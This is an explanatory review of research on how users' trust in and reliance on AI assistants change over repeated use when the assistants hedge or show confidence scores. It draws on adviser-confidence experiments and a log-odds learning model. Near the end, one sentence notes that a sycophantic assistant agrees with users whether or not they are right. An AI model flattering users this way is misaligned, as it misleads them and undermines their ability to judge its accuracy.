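# How trust in AI assistants that express uncertainty changes over repeated use

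## Trust, reliance and hedging over repeated use

AI assistants such as ChatGPT sometimes signal how sure they are of an answer. These confidence cues can be hedges, which are words that mark doubt, such as "I think" or "it might be", or numbers, as when a diagnostic tool puts 80% next to its suggestion. Many experiments have studied how people respond to such cues when they first see them. People who use an assistant every week may also notice over time whether its confident answers hold up and its doubtful ones fail. A smaller and fairly recent set of experiments and field studies tracks how their trust changes with experience.

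A user might ask an assistant ten questions and look up the right answer after each reply. Six of the replies are plain and four include "I think". At the first hedge, the user has little to go on except what those words usually mean between people and the confidence heuristic, the habit of assuming that a more confident source is more accurate. By the last hedge, on the tenth question, the user has seen five of the six plain answers prove right and two of the three earlier hedged answers prove wrong. The user can now draw a tentative conclusion that when this assistant says "I think" on this sort of question, it tends to be wrong. If all three hedged answers had been right, the user would have had some reason to treat the phrase as a verbal tic. Three cases are weak evidence either way, because an assistant that was right 80% of the time regardless of wording would still get at least two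 of three hedged answers wrong about one time in ten.

Users can't assume that assistants hedge the way colleagues do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), an evaluation of how language models word risks, cites work from 2023 in which models reported 94% confidence on average, however good or bad their explanations were. Newer models may do better, but the meaning of a hedge varies from one model to the next, so people have to learn it by use.

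Trust is a user's belief that they can depend on an assistant's answers. Reliance is what the user does with an answer, such as accepting it, following it or betting on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, also distinguishes trust as a subjective attitude from reliance as observable behaviour. It separates over-reliance (accepting a wrong answer) from under-reliance (rejecting a right one).

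A track record is the history of right and wrong answers a user has seen, together with the confidence attached to each. It depends on outcome feedback, which means finding out, after deciding, whether the answer was right. Experimenters can provide this feedback on every round, but users mostly don't get it in daily life. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to ask about things they don't already know, which makes it hard for them to spot errors. The results of dietary or career advice arrive late, a failed job application has many possible causes, and some historical or personal questions never get a settled answer.

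### Calibration, and what each kind of answer costs

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If an assistant gives ten answers with 80% confidence, eight should be right. If only five are, the assistant is overconfident by 30 percentage points, and a user who believes the stated confidence will get five errors instead of the expected two.

Ten answers are not many to judge by, though. If each answer really has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that exactly eight are right is only about 30%, the chance of six or seven is nearly as high, and the chance of five or fewer is about 3%. So a user has decent reason to doubt the 80% figure after five right answers out of ten, but very little after seven.

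Well-calibrated confidence isn't always useful either. An assistant that states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users tell which answers are wrong. An overconfident assistant can be more useful, provided it states lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, because users can learn to read 90% as "probably" and 60% as "probably not". In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) describe this as mental recalibration, in which users form their own mapping from the confidence displayed to the accuracy they expect.

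*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) starts its experiments from four kinds of answer: confident and correct, confident and wrong, unsure and correct, and unsure and wrong. The consequences below assume a user who accepts confident answers and looks elsewhere when the assistant is unsure.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
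|---|---|---|
| **Confident** | The user accepts a right answer and loses no time | The user accepts a false answer (a confident error) |
| **Unsure** | The user spends time finding an answer that was already on the screen (an underconfident correct answer) | The user spends time looking, and has a chance to avoid the error |

When an assistant hedges a correct answer, the user loses roughly the time it takes to do a search. The harm from a confident error depends on what the user needed the answer for, which could be nothing important or could be a court filing. Confident errors are also harder to discover. People who check an answer because it was hedged often find that the assistant was right, while those who accept a confident answer have no particular reason to check it and may never learn that it was false. Outside the laboratory, users probably check hedged answers more often than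 confident ones, which would skew the track record they see.

Records of ordinary use show small differences in the same direction. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to sort 368,644 real replies to chatbot answers into accepting, checking (asking for a source or a confirmation) and challenging. After an answer with uncertain wording, the odds of checking rather than accepting were about 10% higher, and the odds of challenging were about 4% higher. The transcripts do not show whether users checked answers outside the chat.

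### Three questions about repeated use

Studies of repeated use provide evidence on whether confidence cues gain or lose influence with experience, how much a confident error reduces trust, and how trust recovers.

The influence of a confidence cue is easy to confuse with general trust in the assistant. A user might at first accept 90% of confident answers and 50% of hedged ones, then fifty rounds later accept 70% and 30%. This user trusts the assistant less, but the cue influences them as much as before, since the gap is still 40 points. If the figures had instead moved to 75% and 70%, the cue would have lost nearly all its influence while overall acceptance barely changed. Li and Steyvers's model of learning represents baseline trust and sensitivity to stated confidence separately. An experiment can measure changes in the cue's influence by tracking the gap over the rounds. A narrowing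 gap isn't necessarily bad, because the user may have correctly learned to ignore hedges that the assistant makes at random.

To measure how a confident error affects trust, researchers need a comparison group that went through the same rounds without the error. Trust drifts anyway as people get used to a task, so a before-and-after difference combines the effect of the error with that drift. A second group that saw an equally wrong answer at low confidence is also useful, because it separates the effect of sounding sure from the effect of being wrong. A full account would include how far reliance falls on the next few answers, and whether it falls on all of them or only on the confident ones.

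Trust recovery is the return of trust or reliance towards its earlier level after an error. It can be measured against the group's own level before the error or against a group that saw no error, and the results can differ. Suppose a group accepts 80% of answers, drops to 60% after an error and returns to 80% twenty rounds later, by which time a group that saw no error has reached 90%. The first group has regained its earlier level but is still ten percentage points below where it would have been without the error. A usable estimate of recovery therefore gives both the number of rounds and the baseline. Trust repair is anything done to speed recovery, such as an apology or a correction. Testing it requires a further group that sees the error but gets no repair, since some trust may return unaided.

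A study that compares hedged with plain answers only once cannot measure how trust changes over repeated use. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight medical questions in a single session. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine whose answers were either all plain or hedged half the time. People who saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but…") agreed with the engine on 74.8% of questions, compared with 80.9% for those who saw only plain answers. They also answered more questions correctly (72.8% compared with 63.9%).

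This is good evidence of how people respond when they first see an assistant hedge, but it can't show how they would respond after a hundred hedges. Participants weren't given the right answers as they went, and the hedges carried no information. Half of the engine's answers were wrong, and hedges appeared at random on right and wrong answers alike. With feedback and enough rounds, an attentive participant should have concluded that the hedges were worthless. The study leaves open whether real participants would have learned this or kept being more careful after every "I'm not sure". Kim and colleagues themselves warn that people may behave differently over repeated use. A one-off study could be biased in either direction, as Jones and colleagues argue about research on AI persuasion. Such studies understate an assistant's influence if trust builds with use, and overstate it if people learn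 to recognize bad advice.

### Measuring change over time

The most direct way to track trust is to ask people to rate it. Researchers who ask after every round get a curve, while those who ask once at the end can only compare groups. But a flat curve is ambiguous. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed 7,200 rounds from 240 people. In each round, participants saw whether an AI had been right, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of cases.

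Some of those people may have learned nothing. Others may have learned too little to show. The reanalysis compares ratings with a standard formula for updating a belief. If a user starts with belief *p*, held with the weight of *S* earlier observations, then after *c* right and *f* wrong answers the belief should be

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*).

With *p* at 70% and *S* at 10, one right answer should raise the belief to about 73% and one wrong answer should lower it to about 64%. A user who thinks in steps of ten would reasonably leave the slider at 70 after the right answer. Fatigue from being asked thirty times can also make ratings move less. Across all rounds, ratings moved about half as far as the formula prescribes (a slope of 0.494), while among ratings that changed, the slope was 0.949. Excluding unchanged ratings inflates the second figure, but the difference still suggests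 that "people update too weakly" poorly describes what most users did.

Dhuliawala and colleagues had participants bet up to ten cents a round, partly because earlier work had found a difference between what participants report and what they do. Participants bet on their own judgment of whether the AI was right, so someone certain that an answer was wrong could also bet high. The size of a bet is therefore closer to a measure of how well users think they can tell whether the AI is right than of trust in the narrow sense.

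Acceptance is the simplest measure of reliance, but it overstates how much people rely on the assistant, because they sometimes agree with an answer they would have reached anyway. In the medical experiment, a group with no access to the engine still matched its answers 58.4% of the time. Researchers can correct for this by asking for an answer before and after showing the advice, and counting a changed answer as reliance. Jones and colleagues do this and also record how much the person's confidence changed.

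These behavioural measures need to be reported separately for the assistant's correct and incorrect answers, because a single agreement rate combines any benefit of hedging with any harm. Kim and colleagues made this split in an exploratory analysis of impersonal hedges ("It's not clear, but…"). When the engine was wrong, participants' accuracy was 48.0% with hedged answers and 32.8% with unhedged answers in the same group. When the engine was right, hedging was associated with lower accuracy, 83.1% compared with 94.8%.

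People's ratings of their trust in an assistant often don't match how much they rely on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the correlation between the two across people was on average quite low. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants followed an assistant on 61% of final questions after it had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, yet in a survey at the end of the session they gave it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. They had felt unsure of those final questions, and guessing alone would have produced a switch about 40% of the time, but even allowing for this, they relied a good deal on an assistant they went on to rate poorly.

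Trust ratings can correlate weakly with reliance because a rating covers the assistant as a whole, while a decision concerns one question. A user who rates the assistant low may still accept its answer because they have no better idea and don't want to spend ten minutes finding one. A low correlation across people is also compatible with a close link within each person. For example, cautious users may rate everything low but still rely on the assistant more on days when their own rating is higher. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes a link of this kind, in which the trust a user reports after one decision predicts whether they will switch to the AI's answer on the next. Testing this requires measuring both trust and reliance repeatedly in the same people.

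## Human advisers whose confidence can be checked against their accuracy

Well before chatbots existed, psychologists compared trust with reliance using human advisers, or fictional ones presented as human. Their experiments produced two rival predictions about how people respond when an adviser's confidence doesn't match their accuracy. One is that people keep favouring the confident adviser because they treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. The other is that they rate the adviser lower once they see that the confidence was unjustified.

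### The confidence heuristic and the calibration hypothesis

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) provides the main evidence for the confidence heuristic. In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser was moderate and reasonably well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), the advisers always agreed on whether a stock was more likely to rise or fall, and both were right on 18 of 24 stocks, but the overconfident one was 15 points more confident, saying 80% where the moderate one said 65%. Students saw how the stocks turned out and still tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Two thirds would rather have hired that adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU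 study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001). In the third experiment, greater confidence also led students to think that more of an adviser's predictions had been right.

Students may have taken the track record into account and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Suppose the moderate adviser always says 75%, the overconfident one always says 90%, and both are right on 18 of 24 stocks. The overconfident adviser's figure is then closer to the outcome on 18 stocks and further from it on six, and its average miss is 30 points, compared with 37.5 for the moderate adviser. The moderate adviser scores better only if large misses count disproportionately, as they do when each miss is squared. A student who judged advisers by how close they came each time would reasonably have picked the overconfident one, although this explains less well why students thought that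 adviser had been right more often.

More recent work suggests that the heuristic has limits. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, a thesis by Woo (2025), reviews experiments on sports results and stock prices in which people were not averse to uncertain advice.

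The rival prediction, which researchers call the calibration hypothesis, comes from mock trials. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments, which Jarrett (2007) describes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness made a mistake, saying that a campus thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the sure witness more credible than the uncertain one when neither had made the mistake, but less credible when both had. An uncertain prosecution witness who had made the mistake was as likely to lead to a guilty verdict as a sure witness who had made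 none.

In the other experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Then they found the unconfident one more credible. The mistakes were unrelated to the accident, but they were evidence of how well each witness's confidence matched their accuracy. In a follow-up, *The benefits of knowing what you know* (2008), Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun argue that people assume that confidence is a valid cue until they get evidence about it.

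The two lines of work tested quite different situations. Readers of the transcript saw a single obvious error, while students watching the stocks had to notice a 15-point exaggeration spread over 24 predictions.

### What five rounds of feedback changed

Sah and colleagues investigated when each prediction holds. In their first study, 184 people, nearly all students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs by dividing their confidence among 14 ten-pound ranges. They then saw the range that an adviser thought most likely, with the adviser's confidence as a percentage. Participants believed that the adviser had seen a full-body picture, and they could revise their own estimates after seeing the advice.

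Each participant had one of four fictional advisers. The adviser was either confident (95% on average) or unconfident (30%), and either right on all of the first five photographs or wrong on all five. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. On the last five, the adviser was always right but gave no confidence figure, and participants got no feedback. At the end, participants rated the adviser on six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor".

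The measure of reliance was the weight of advice:

weight of advice = distance moved from the first estimate / distance from the first estimate to the advice.

Someone who starts at 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 of a possible 20 pounds and scores 0.75.

After five rounds, participants rated confident advisers higher than less confident ones if the advisers had been right (4.00 compared with 3.67 on a five-point scale), and lower if they had been wrong (2.23 compared with 2.84). But the advisers' confidence had no detectable effect on the weight of advice, either during the feedback or after it stopped. The weight was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones.

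Sah and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the mismatch. The weight of advice may be a noisier measure than an average of six ratings. Ratings may capture what people consciously think of an adviser, while revisions also reflect influences they aren't aware of. Or credibility and persuasiveness may have different causes.

*Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers or take their confidence at face value?* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) gives a simpler and more convincing explanation. Each adviser was always right or always wrong during the feedback, so participants gained nothing by tracking confidence.

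Someone whose adviser has been wrong five times in a row has reason to discount the sixth estimate, whatever percentage comes with it. The formula may also hide a difference because it counts movement in any direction, so a participant who moved away from a distrusted adviser's estimate would still score as influenced.

In the second study, 377 participants judged five photographs. They either got free feedback on the adviser, got none, or could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. Each photograph could earn them at most two tickets.

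| Feedback on the adviser | Weight of advice, confident adviser | Weight of advice, unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

With free feedback, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, participants relied much more on confident advisers and rated them higher (3.54 compared with 3.20), whether or not the advice was right.

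When participants could buy feedback up to five times, those with an unconfident adviser bought it 1.58 times on average, and those with a confident adviser 0.63 times. People therefore checked least where an unnoticed error would do the most harm. Among participants who never bought feedback, the weight of advice was 0.83 for confident advisers and 0.42 for unconfident ones. Among buyers, the adviser's confidence made no difference to this weight. But participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers may have been more sceptical to begin with.

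When feedback was free, overconfidence also lowered an adviser's ratings more than underconfidence did. Participants rated accurate advisers about equally whether they were unconfident (4.27) or confident (4.41), but again rated inaccurate advisers lower when they were confident (2.39) than when they were unconfident (2.98).

These results probably differ from Price and Stone's because the exaggeration was much easier to see. Confident and unconfident advisers were 65 points apart instead of 15, and participants could win money by being accurate.

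### Correcting an adviser's confidence

An adviser who is sometimes right and sometimes wrong is harder to judge. Stanciu and Fiser illustrate this with two classmates, Anna and Emma, who both scored 70% on their last maths test. After that test, Anna thought all her answers were right, while Emma estimated her own score at 60%, so Anna overestimated by 30 points and Emma underestimated by 10. When a student now asks who can solve an equation, Anna is 90% confident and Emma is 70% confident. Adjusting for their earlier errors puts Anna's real chance at about 60% and Emma's at about 80%, which makes Emma the better choice even though she is less confident.

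Stanciu and Fiser call these corrected figures recalibrated confidence, meaning the probability that an adviser is right given their stated confidence. Li and Steyvers describe a corresponding mental recalibration for AI.

To test whether people make this correction, the researchers had 60 participants watch two fictional players decide, 120 times, whether an alien was in the left or the right picture. The players marked their confidence on a slider, and then the correct answer appeared. Every 30 rounds, participants also saw each player's score and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, using only the players' answers and confidence. The players disagreed on every bet, and participants learned their winnings only at the end. Everyone did the task twice, with different pairs of players.

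For half the participants, the main test paired a calibrated player with an equally accurate one whose confidence was about 15 points too low. If participants had corrected for this, they would have sided with the underconfident player unless the calibrated player's confidence was more than 15 points higher. Instead, they tended to side with the calibrated player even when that player's confidence was up to about 4 points lower.

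The other half of the participants saw a calibrated player and an overconfident one. Their best strategy was to side with the calibrated player even when that player was 15 points less confident. On average, they sided with whichever player was more confident, though individuals varied widely.

Participants did not correct for a constant bias in stated confidence, but inattention doesn't explain this failure. In a control task with two equally confident players, they learned which one was right more often and favoured that player by about 13 points of confidence, close to the ideal 15.

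Calibration did have a coarser effect, in that the more confident player had extra influence when calibrated but not when overconfident. When participants chose a partner for a similar future task, 77% preferred the calibrated player to the underconfident one. In the other comparison, 60% preferred the overconfident player to the calibrated one, a split that could be due to chance. Stanciu and Fiser accept that people may have been using the confidence heuristic throughout, with a noisy sense of accuracy. The slider also had only verbal labels, which could have made a 15-point bias hard to see.

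### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Participants in the photograph study who got no feedback couldn't tell accurate advisers from inaccurate ones. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) tested whether people can learn the difference without feedback over hundreds of rounds. In their first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly flashed boxes held more dots, stated their confidence, heard a recorded adviser and then revised their judgment. Half heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

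In Pescetelli and Yeung's study, four advisers each appeared 100 times. All said "I'm sure" half the time and "I think" the other half, but their records differed. The researchers call an adviser calibrated if the adviser is more confident when right than when wrong.

| Adviser | Right after "I'm sure" | Right after "I think" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, calibrated | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Accurate, uncalibrated | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
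| Inaccurate, calibrated | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Inaccurate, uncalibrated | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The inaccurate but calibrated adviser is the most informative of the four, because a listener can accept every "I'm sure" answer and do the opposite after most "I think" answers.

Participants gave higher trust ratings to accurate advisers and to calibrated ones, and changed their own confidence more in response to their advice. "I'm sure" influenced participants more than "I think", and this gap was wider for calibrated advisers. None of these effects differed reliably between the groups with and without feedback, but with only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. When the group without feedback was analysed alone, the wider gap for calibrated advisers was not statistically reliable. The effects showed no reliable change over the ten blocks of trials.

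People can learn without feedback because agreement carries information about accuracy. If a user is right with probability *a*, an adviser with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-way question with probability

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

A user who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate one on 54%, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. A user who is only guessing agrees with every adviser half the time, and so can't use agreement to tell which adviser is more accurate.

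Users can judge an adviser better by taking their own confidence into account. If they are 95% sure and well calibrated, an adviser who disagrees is probably wrong, but if they are nearly guessing, disagreement is almost no evidence of the adviser's error. Pescetelli and Yeung found that a model using this rule tracked participants' revised confidence more closely than one that only counted agreements.

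Both rules can mislead when the user and adviser make the same mistakes. In a second experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately. One adviser was only 60% accurate but agreed with participants 80% of the time, and did so slightly more often when they were wrong than when they were right, so this adviser's agreement should have made them less sure. Without feedback, people's trust ratings rose with agreement and showed no effect of accuracy, although accurate advisers did have somewhat more influence on their answers. With feedback, accuracy had the larger effect on ratings, but people still gave higher ratings to advisers who agreed with them more often.

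A third experiment, with 48 people in the analysis, compared three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. Without feedback, participants rated highest the adviser who tended to agree with them when they were confident. With feedback, they preferred the adviser who agreed more often when they were right but unsure, which is when support is most useful. Some differences between pairs of advisers were not reliable, but feedback clearly changed which adviser people favoured.

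### How quickly a reputation forms

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and their willingness to pay for it in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. According to Woo, people usually move 20% to 40% of the way towards the adviser's opinion, so the participants judging photographs moved unusually far, probably because they thought their adviser had seen better pictures. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that advisers' reputations formed rapidly and that people revised them asymmetrically, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

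Sensible learning would produce some asymmetry between the effects of right and wrong answers. In the earlier example of belief updating, a wrong answer moved a 70% belief more than twice as far as a right one, because an error is more surprising from an adviser who is usually right. If the user expects the adviser to be right only 30% of the time, a right answer has the larger effect. To show that people overreact to errors, an experiment has to find a larger drop than the formula gives.

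The order of successes and errors also matters. In *First Impressions Matter*, an experiment on online financial advice, consumers more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad. The formula gives the same final belief in either order, so this preference departs from it. The preference is compatible with Yaniv and Kleinberger's result, since an early run of good advice could reduce the effect of later errors even if each error still lowers trust more than a success raises it.

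### What the human studies predict for AI

If people treat an AI assistant like these advisers, users who get no feedback will probably give its confident answers more weight and check them less. With feedback, a confident error is likely to lower trust ratings more than a hedged one, while reliance may depend mostly on how often the assistant is right. Users will probably also find it easier to learn that an assistant is accurate than to correct for a constant exaggeration in its percentages. Experiments with AI confidence scores have since tested this last prediction over fifty rounds.

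The advisers in these experiments were already rather machine-like, since most were fictional and communicated through percentages, sliders or recorded phrases. But people may explain an AI assistant's errors differently from a human adviser's. Stanciu and Fiser suggest that participants may read miscalibration as a sign of bad faith, and Woo cites evidence that people sometimes choose to punish uncalibrated advisers. Users who don't attribute motives to software might forgive a confident error more easily, or they might see it as a defect that will recur and trust the assistant less than they would a person.

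An assistant's accuracy can also vary widely between subjects, whereas each laboratory adviser did one task with fixed accuracy. A user who has learned how reliable "I'm sure" is on cooking questions may still know little about how reliable it is on tax law.

Agreement is also likely to be a poorer guide to accuracy with AI. It carries no information when users ask about things they can only guess at. When users include their opinion in the question, a sycophantic assistant will agree whether or not they are right, much like the agreeable but inaccurate adviser in the dot experiment.

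## Fifty rounds of learning what an AI's confidence scores mean

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers found that within fifty rounds, participants could correct quite well for an AI that always exaggerated its confidence. Many failed to do so when higher confidence scores meant the AI was less likely to be right.

### What there was to learn

Two hundred people took part, in four groups. In each of 50 rounds, an AI gave an answer and a confidence score in a task about dots. The participant predicted whether the answer was right and then found out. One group had a standard AI, and the other three had AIs whose scores were, respectively, too high, too low, and on a reversed scale.

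All four AIs were right half the time, and participants could not judge the dots themselves. Someone who always predicted "right", always predicted "wrong" or tossed a coin would therefore score about 50%. To do reliably better, a participant had to use the confidence scores. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, someone who accepted every answer would have scored 80% without looking at the scores, and the researchers would have had trouble telling whether a participant had learned what the scores meant or simply trusted the AI.

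With the overconfident AI, participants' predictions were right 55% of the time early in the session and 87% late in the session. With the reversed AI, their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. Participants also improved with the standard and underconfident AIs.

The early figures fit the confidence heuristic. People who take inflated scores at face value accept most answers, half of which are wrong, so they do little better than chance. With the reversed scale, the same habit leads them to accept wrong answers and reject right ones, which explains how a group can start below 50%.

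### The learning model

Li and Steyvers fitted a model that turns each confidence score into a belief that the answer is right, and then adjusts after feedback. It works in log odds. The log odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is 0 for 50%, about 0.41 for 60% and about 2.20 for 90%. The belief lies on a straight line:

log odds of belief = *b* + *w* × log odds of stated confidence.

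The number *b* is baseline trust. When the AI states 50%, the second term is zero and the user's belief depends only on *b*, so a *b* of 0.6 means that the user gives such an answer a 65% chance of being right. The number *w* is confidence sensitivity. A user whose *w* is zero ignores the scores, and one whose *w* is negative trusts an answer less when its score is higher. A user who takes every score at face value has a *b* of 0 and a *w* of 1.

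A straight line may look like an arbitrary choice, but there is a good reason for it. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, modelled an AI whose scores, in log odds, form two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. If the curves have means *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ and standard deviation *σ*, Bayes' rule gives exactly such a line, with

*w* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ*²

*b* = log odds of the AI's accuracy − *w* × (*μ*₁ + *μ*₀) / 2.

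Suppose an overconfident AI inflates all its scores by the same amount in log odds. Both curves move up together, so the ideal *w* stays the same and the user only has to lower *b*, which adjusts their general trust in the AI. A reversed scale swaps the two curves, so the user has to change the sign of *w*, which means reinterpreting what the AI's confidence means.

Learning starts from the prediction error, which is the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) minus the belief. After each round, the model makes two changes:

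new *b* = *b* + *α*ᵇ × prediction error

new *w* = *w* + *α*ʷ × prediction error × log odds of stated confidence.

This is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule from research on conditioning. The learning rates *α*ᵇ and *α*ʷ set how far each number moves, and each rate has one value for right answers and another for wrong ones. The last factor in the second equation is zero at 50%, so the user learns nothing about whether the scale works from an answer given at that confidence. Below 50% the factor is negative, so a wrong answer given at 20% raises *w*, as it should, because the low confidence was justified.

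For the group with the overconfident AI, the mean learning rates were as follows.

| | After a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline trust (*α*ᵇ) | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Confidence sensitivity (*α*ʷ) | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The pattern reversed with the underconfident AI. Baseline trust changed more after right answers than after wrong ones (0.51 compared with 0.14), while sensitivity changed more after wrong answers (0.49 compared with 0.04). Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal how an AI is miscalibrated. These are confident errors when the AI is overconfident and correct answers given with low confidence when it is underconfident.

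### What a confident error costs in the model

The example below uses the model to calculate the effect of a single error. It is an illustration, not a result from the experiment. The user starts at *b* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.6, close to where participants began, and the rates are the overconfident group's means.

The AI states 90% confidence in an answer. The log odds of the user's belief are 0.6 + 0.6 × 2.20 = 1.92, which is a belief of about 87%. The answer turns out to be wrong, so the prediction error is −0.87. Baseline trust falls by 0.46 × 0.87 = 0.40, to 0.20. Sensitivity falls by 0.05 × 0.87 × 2.20 = 0.10, to 0.50. The next time the AI states 90%, the log odds are 0.20 + 0.50 × 2.20, or about 1.31, which is a belief of about 79%.

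If the AI had instead made its error at 60% confidence, the user would have seen a 70% chance that the answer was right, and the prediction error would have been smaller. The user's belief in the next answer given at 90% confidence would have dropped only to about 83%. In this example, a confident error lowers that belief roughly twice as much as a hesitant one.

Now suppose that the AI makes the confident error and then gives a right answer at 90%.

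| | Belief in a 90% answer | Belief in a 60% answer |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 87% | 70% |
| After a wrong answer at 90% | 79% | 60% |
| After a right answer at 90% follows | 87% | 64% |

One correct answer restores the user's belief in confident answers, but belief in hesitant ones recovers less than half of what it lost. The correct answer raises *b* only from 0.20 to 0.26, while *w* rises from 0.50 to 0.76, which accounts for about 90% of the recovery in the log odds for a 90% answer. The user now trusts the AI less in general but gives its high scores more weight. Someone who measured belief only in the 90% answers would wrongly conclude that the error had no lasting effect.

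The example also helps explain why errors affect trust more than successes do. From the starting point, a wrong answer given with 90% confidence lowers baseline trust by 0.40, while a right one raises it by 0.04. The learning rates account for a factor of 1.6 in this difference, and the rest arises because an error is more surprising.

Real users may not recover this quickly. The formula is nonlinear, so putting average rates into it doesn't show how an average user behaves, and a user with a lower *α*ʷ would need several right answers to recover. The rates also stay fixed throughout the session, so the fiftieth answer can move a belief as easily as the first. In the belief-updating formula that Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju used, each new answer counts for less as the track record grows. A model with fixed rates will tend to predict quick recovery even from an error late in a long record, but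 bets in the sixty-round game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues recovered slowly.

### Less trust in the AI, more use of its scores

The two numbers changed quite differently over the 50 rounds. The last column below shows the stated confidence at which a user with the group's final average values would think the AI had a 50% chance of being right.

| AI | Baseline trust, first to last round | Sensitivity, first to last round | Even chance at |
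|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.61 to 0.27 | about 0.5 to 2.8 | 48% |
| Overconfident | 0.62 to −1.9 | about 0.5 to 2.8 | 66% |
| Underconfident | 0.57 to 2.5 | about 0.5 to 2.8 | 29% |
| Reversed | 0.60 to 0.45 | 0.59 to −1.2 | 59%, with higher scores trusted less |

With the overconfident AI, baseline trust fell substantially while sensitivity rose about fivefold. The average values imply that people initially saw about an 86% chance that an answer given with 90% confidence was correct, and about a 70% chance for one given with 60% confidence. By the end, the implied chances were almost 99% and about 32%. The gap, which measures how much the AI's stated confidence influenced people, grew from 16 percentage points to 67.

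This group therefore shows that users can come to trust an AI less without learning to ignore its confidence scores. A questionnaire about trust in the AI could well have shown a decline, and a researcher might have wrongly inferred that the scores no longer influenced participants. Conversely, a user who learns to ignore an accurate assistant's random hedges would have a rising *b* and a *w* close to zero.

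Participants also became more sensitive to the standard AI's scores, which had no added bias to correct for, so the scores' growing influence was not just a reaction to being misled. At first, participants treated scores of 60% and 90% as fairly similar, and feedback taught them that the difference was large.

### Why people corrected the AI but not the human advisers

These results conflict with those of Stanciu and Fiser, whose participants saw 120 judgments from two fictional players and didn't correct for a constant bias of 15 points. The size of the bias probably doesn't explain the difference, because participants with the overconfident AI made a correction of similar size. They ended up treating a confidence score of about 66% as an even chance, which is a correction of 16 points at that part of the scale.

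The type of practice is a more likely explanation. Li and Steyvers's participants made a prediction in every round and then learned whether it was right. Stanciu and Fiser's participants only watched at first. In a tenth of the rounds they had to say whether a player had just been right, which tested their attention but didn't require a prediction. When they started betting, they got no feedback until the end. If people learn by comparing outcomes with their own expectations, as in the model, they should learn less by watching.

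The decisions also differed. A participant with one AI could do well with a cutoff, such as "believe it above 66%", without learning how often the AI was right when it gave a score of 80%. Stanciu and Fiser's bets required participants to compare two corrected scores. Participants seem to have avoided weighing both scores even when they reported how sure they were. Their confidence closely followed that of the player they sided with and barely depended on how confident the other player was in the opposite answer.

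The cutoff explanation makes the AI result somewhat less impressive. A rise to 87% accuracy shows that participants could sort the AI's answers into probably right and probably wrong, but doesn't by itself show that they could estimate how likely a given answer was to be right. Li and Steyvers did also find that participants' judgments became better aligned with the AI's actual accuracy. Offering the same participants bets at different odds would test their ability to estimate likelihood directly, because a cutoff for even bets is little help in deciding whether to risk nine dollars to win one.

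### The people who could not reverse the scale

In the reversed group, 44% of participants failed to learn that higher scores meant lower accuracy, so the group's late accuracy of 69% is an average of learners and non-learners. If the non-learners were still guessing at 50%, the learners must have been right about 84% of the time, almost as often as the people with the overconfident AI.

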